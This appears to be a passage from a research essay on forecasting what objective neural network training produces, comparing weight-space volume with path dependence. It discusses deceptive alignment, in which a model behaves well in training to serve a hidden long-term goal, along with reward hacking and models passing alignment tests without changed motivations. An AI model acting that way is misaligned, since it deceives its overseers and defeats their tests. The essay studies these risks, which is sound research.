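Nobody can yet compute a reach factor for a real objective, because researchers have no agreed test for which functions pursue a given objective and cannot measure the volumes accurately enough. For volumes as small as Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of 1 in 10^360,000,000, estimating the odds to within a factor of 1,000 requires knowing the difference between two such exponents to within 3. Estimating P_OPT requires many complete training runs, and anyone who had those runs could get the forecast directly from their results. The reach factor would therefore be most useful if researchers could estimate it in small models and apply it to large ones, but nobody has shown that the estimates hold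 for large models.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from. Two runs can produce different training sets, and therefore different posteriors. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of reward hacking because the models never tried them. A strategy that a model never tries earns no reward, however much posterior mass it might have.

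### High and low path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is high, the circuits a network learns early survive and influence what it learns later. A forecaster should then study the stages of training and the order in which features appear, including which early features make later ones easier to learn or unnecessary. Tests halfway through training would help predict the final model, and early interventions could have lasting effects.

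If path dependence is low, similar training processes converge on similar solutions, and better circuits often replace early ones. A forecaster can then mostly ignore the order of learning and compare the final solutions, for example by how simple they are or how much computation they need. A reassuring test result halfway through training would be weaker evidence, because later changes could remove whatever the test found. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic between the two views. Their idea closest to the reach factor is the "findability" of a solution, which depends on whether training has a path to it and whether that path is fast enough to avoid being blocked by other features.

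Hubinger applies both the low and high path-dependence views to deceptive alignment. On the low path-dependence view, deceptive models have the advantage of being simpler, because almost any long-term goal will do, while an aligned model has to represent a complicated training objective. But they are slower, because they need extra computation to work out that they should cooperate. On the high path-dependence view, Hubinger compares how many steps each kind of model takes to build and how much each step improves performance. Turning a crude existing goal into a long-term one seems to take few steps and improve performance a lot. Hubinger concludes that deception is the likely default on either view.

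One commenter objected that a deceptive model also has to represent the training objective to determine what to imitate. An aligned model could refer to the same representation, so its goal might be no more complicated. This is a serious problem for the simplicity argument, because the deceptive model's supposed advantage depends on leaving that shared representation out of its complexity.

Hubinger mostly treats the two views as separate worlds, but acknowledges cases in between. The two views could be combined using the equation for the odds. Arguments from simplicity are roughly about P_B(A|S)/P_B(B|S), and arguments from the length and steepness of training paths are about R(A)/R(B). A forecast needs both ratios, and a large advantage in one can outweigh a disadvantage in the other.

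### Variation is not enough

Hubinger cites the 100 copies of BERT that generalized differently as evidence for high path dependence. But independent posterior samples also vary, so random variation between runs is not the kind of path dependence that distinguishes gradient descent from Bayesian sampling.

The same problem affects experiments with ambiguous training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models on strings of brackets. The data fitted both a rule requiring properly matched brackets and a rule requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which also accepts ")(". The rule a model learned varied with the random seed and the training settings, and the model's attention patterns helped to predict which rule it had learned. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024) found that LSTMs, an older type of network,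 consistently learned a hierarchical rule instead of a counting rule, while transformers varied. A volume account can explain this difference, because changing the architecture changes the prior.

The comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post include an example where the path seems to matter more directly. A commenter trained a network of 500 neurons on toy data with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, and removed the penalty after about 100 steps. For at least 5,000 more steps, the network's decision boundary differed from that of a network trained without the penalty throughout. The commenter argued that a simple intervention can lead to an outcome that fewer than one in 10¹⁵ ordinary runs would reach. Another participant accepted that this was possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters among ordinary runs. Both uses of the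 term are reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to predict the result of a fixed training process or to find out what changing the process can do.

Path dependence may also vary within a run. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly. This supports studying early training to explain why two particular runs differ, but it doesn't show that early training changes the overall probabilities of different outcomes, since a tiny random change may do no more than a new random seed would.

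Fine-tuning may depend less on the path when pretraining has come closer to convergence. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) bases this suggestion partly on comparing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model that was pretrained for much longer. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often had barriers of higher loss between them, while copies of RoBERTa did not. Its extension of this idea to larger models was speculative.

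### The case for using volume

Volume often predicts the results of training well. If the factor-of-ten agreement that Mingard and colleagues usually found for common functions also held for objectives, R(A)/R(B) could be no smaller than 1/100, and training in the worked case would still be at least 10 times as likely to find A as B. Volume would then predict the learned objective well whenever the posterior odds were large.

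Researchers have found much larger reach factors mainly in small models, often on tasks designed to produce them. Some disagreements also shrink with longer training, as in grokking. But direct comparisons are possible only in small models, so the lack of known failures in large models is weak evidence that they don't occur.

A volume-based forecast also avoids the main error in some arguments that count possible goals. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming, gives a version in which more possible goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million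 possible problems, and the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, but trained networks generalize.

This is a good objection to counting functions as if they were equally likely, but not to measuring their volume, because simple functions can occupy vastly more of weight space than complicated ones. Likewise, there may be more possible deceptive goals than aligned ones, but that doesn't establish which group has the larger total volume.

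Belrose and Pope also discuss networks that fit their training data but do little better than chance on new examples. Some of these are close in weight space to a network that SGD found, which had 98.5% test accuracy. Training could rarely produce the bad networks because they have little volume or because their reach factors are small. Their distance from the trained network doesn't show which explanation is right.

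### The case against

The evidence for volume comes mostly from ordinary test inputs, whereas the danger from a bad objective may come from unusual ones. Suppose A and B lead to different behaviour on one input in 100,000. Their average accuracies can then differ by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no input on which they differ. Among ten million similar requests a day, a deployed system would receive about 100 such inputs. The accuracy gaps measured between training and sampling are therefore weak evidence of which objective each would produce.

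Even perfect agreement between training and sampling on a test set would not rule out the reversal in the worked case. Suppose half of training runs and half of posterior samples end in a group of functions that give the same answers on every test input. The group's reach factor is then 1. But within the group, A could be 1,000 times as probable as B under the posterior, while training reached B 10 times as often as A. Mingard and colleagues' comparison on 100 images could not detect this kind of difference.

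Average reward has the same weakness as average accuracy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can come close to the highest average reward while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if every training environment offers the same maximum reward and the intended and unintended goals conflict in only 0.1% of them, a policy that earns nothing in those environments loses at most 0.1% of the average reward there. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the policy's largest shortfall from the best possible reward in any environment, so a conflict matters just as much when it is rare. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied environments, although they didn't always find the minimax solution.

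These methods find situations where the objectives lead to different behaviour. Once training has to fit an example that B gets wrong, both sampling and gradient descent rule out B. The reach factor matters for the objectives that remain after such tests. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) warns that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations, and calls for evidence that distinguishes between competing explanations of its behaviour on rare inputs.

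The case against volume is stronger the more the reach factors of realistic objectives differ. A tenfold difference would rarely overturn posterior odds of a million to one, but a difference as large as those in the matrix experiments could. For now, it seems reasonable to start from volume but give little weight to precise odds derived from it.

### Objectives with several parts

Some objectives may be hard to build gradually, which is one reason to expect unequal reach factors. Hebbar and Hubinger mention features that take many successive steps to build and whose components aren't useful on their own. Gradient descent has a similar problem with parities, but it can learn staircases one part at a time. By analogy, an objective that needs several ideas at once may be almost unreachable until training rewards the ideas separately.

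Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond training, some knowledge of the training process, and the inference that good behaviour now will serve the goal later. If none of these improved performance alone, gradient descent might have to develop all three together. But Hubinger points out that knowledge of training could help a model answer questions about machine learning or carry out tasks in the world. Gradient descent might then develop that knowledge for unrelated reasons, leaving only the other two to develop together.

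This is only an analogy. The staircase theorems count input variables, and there is no established way to count the ideas in an objective. The theorems also concern networks that start with random weights, but a pretrained language model already has many useful features. Adding the easier terms of a staircase also changes the training data, so it can change the posterior as well as the reach factor.

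*Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task* (2023) is a partial precedent for testing the analogy. The researchers trained networks on two preliminary tasks before a more complex strategy for 6 by 6 Sudoku puzzles, then measured how well the networks generalized to unfamiliar cases. A test of the reach factor would need a task with two possible objectives, one simple and one made of several parts, that produce the same behaviour on all the training data. The data would also include exercises that reward each part separately.

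One group of networks would learn the parts first, and another would see the same examples in random order. Both groups would then train on the complete dataset until they fitted it. The two groups would have identical posteriors, so any lasting difference in how often they learned the composite objective would have to come from its reach factor. The experimenters would need to keep training long after the networks fitted the data, in case one group was only slower to reach the same objective.

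A second experiment could remove the exercises for one part, then for two, and so on. If the staircase analogy holds, the composite objective would become much harder to learn as more parts went unrewarded. Removing exercises changes the posterior, so this experiment would need networks small enough for Bayesian sampling as well as training.
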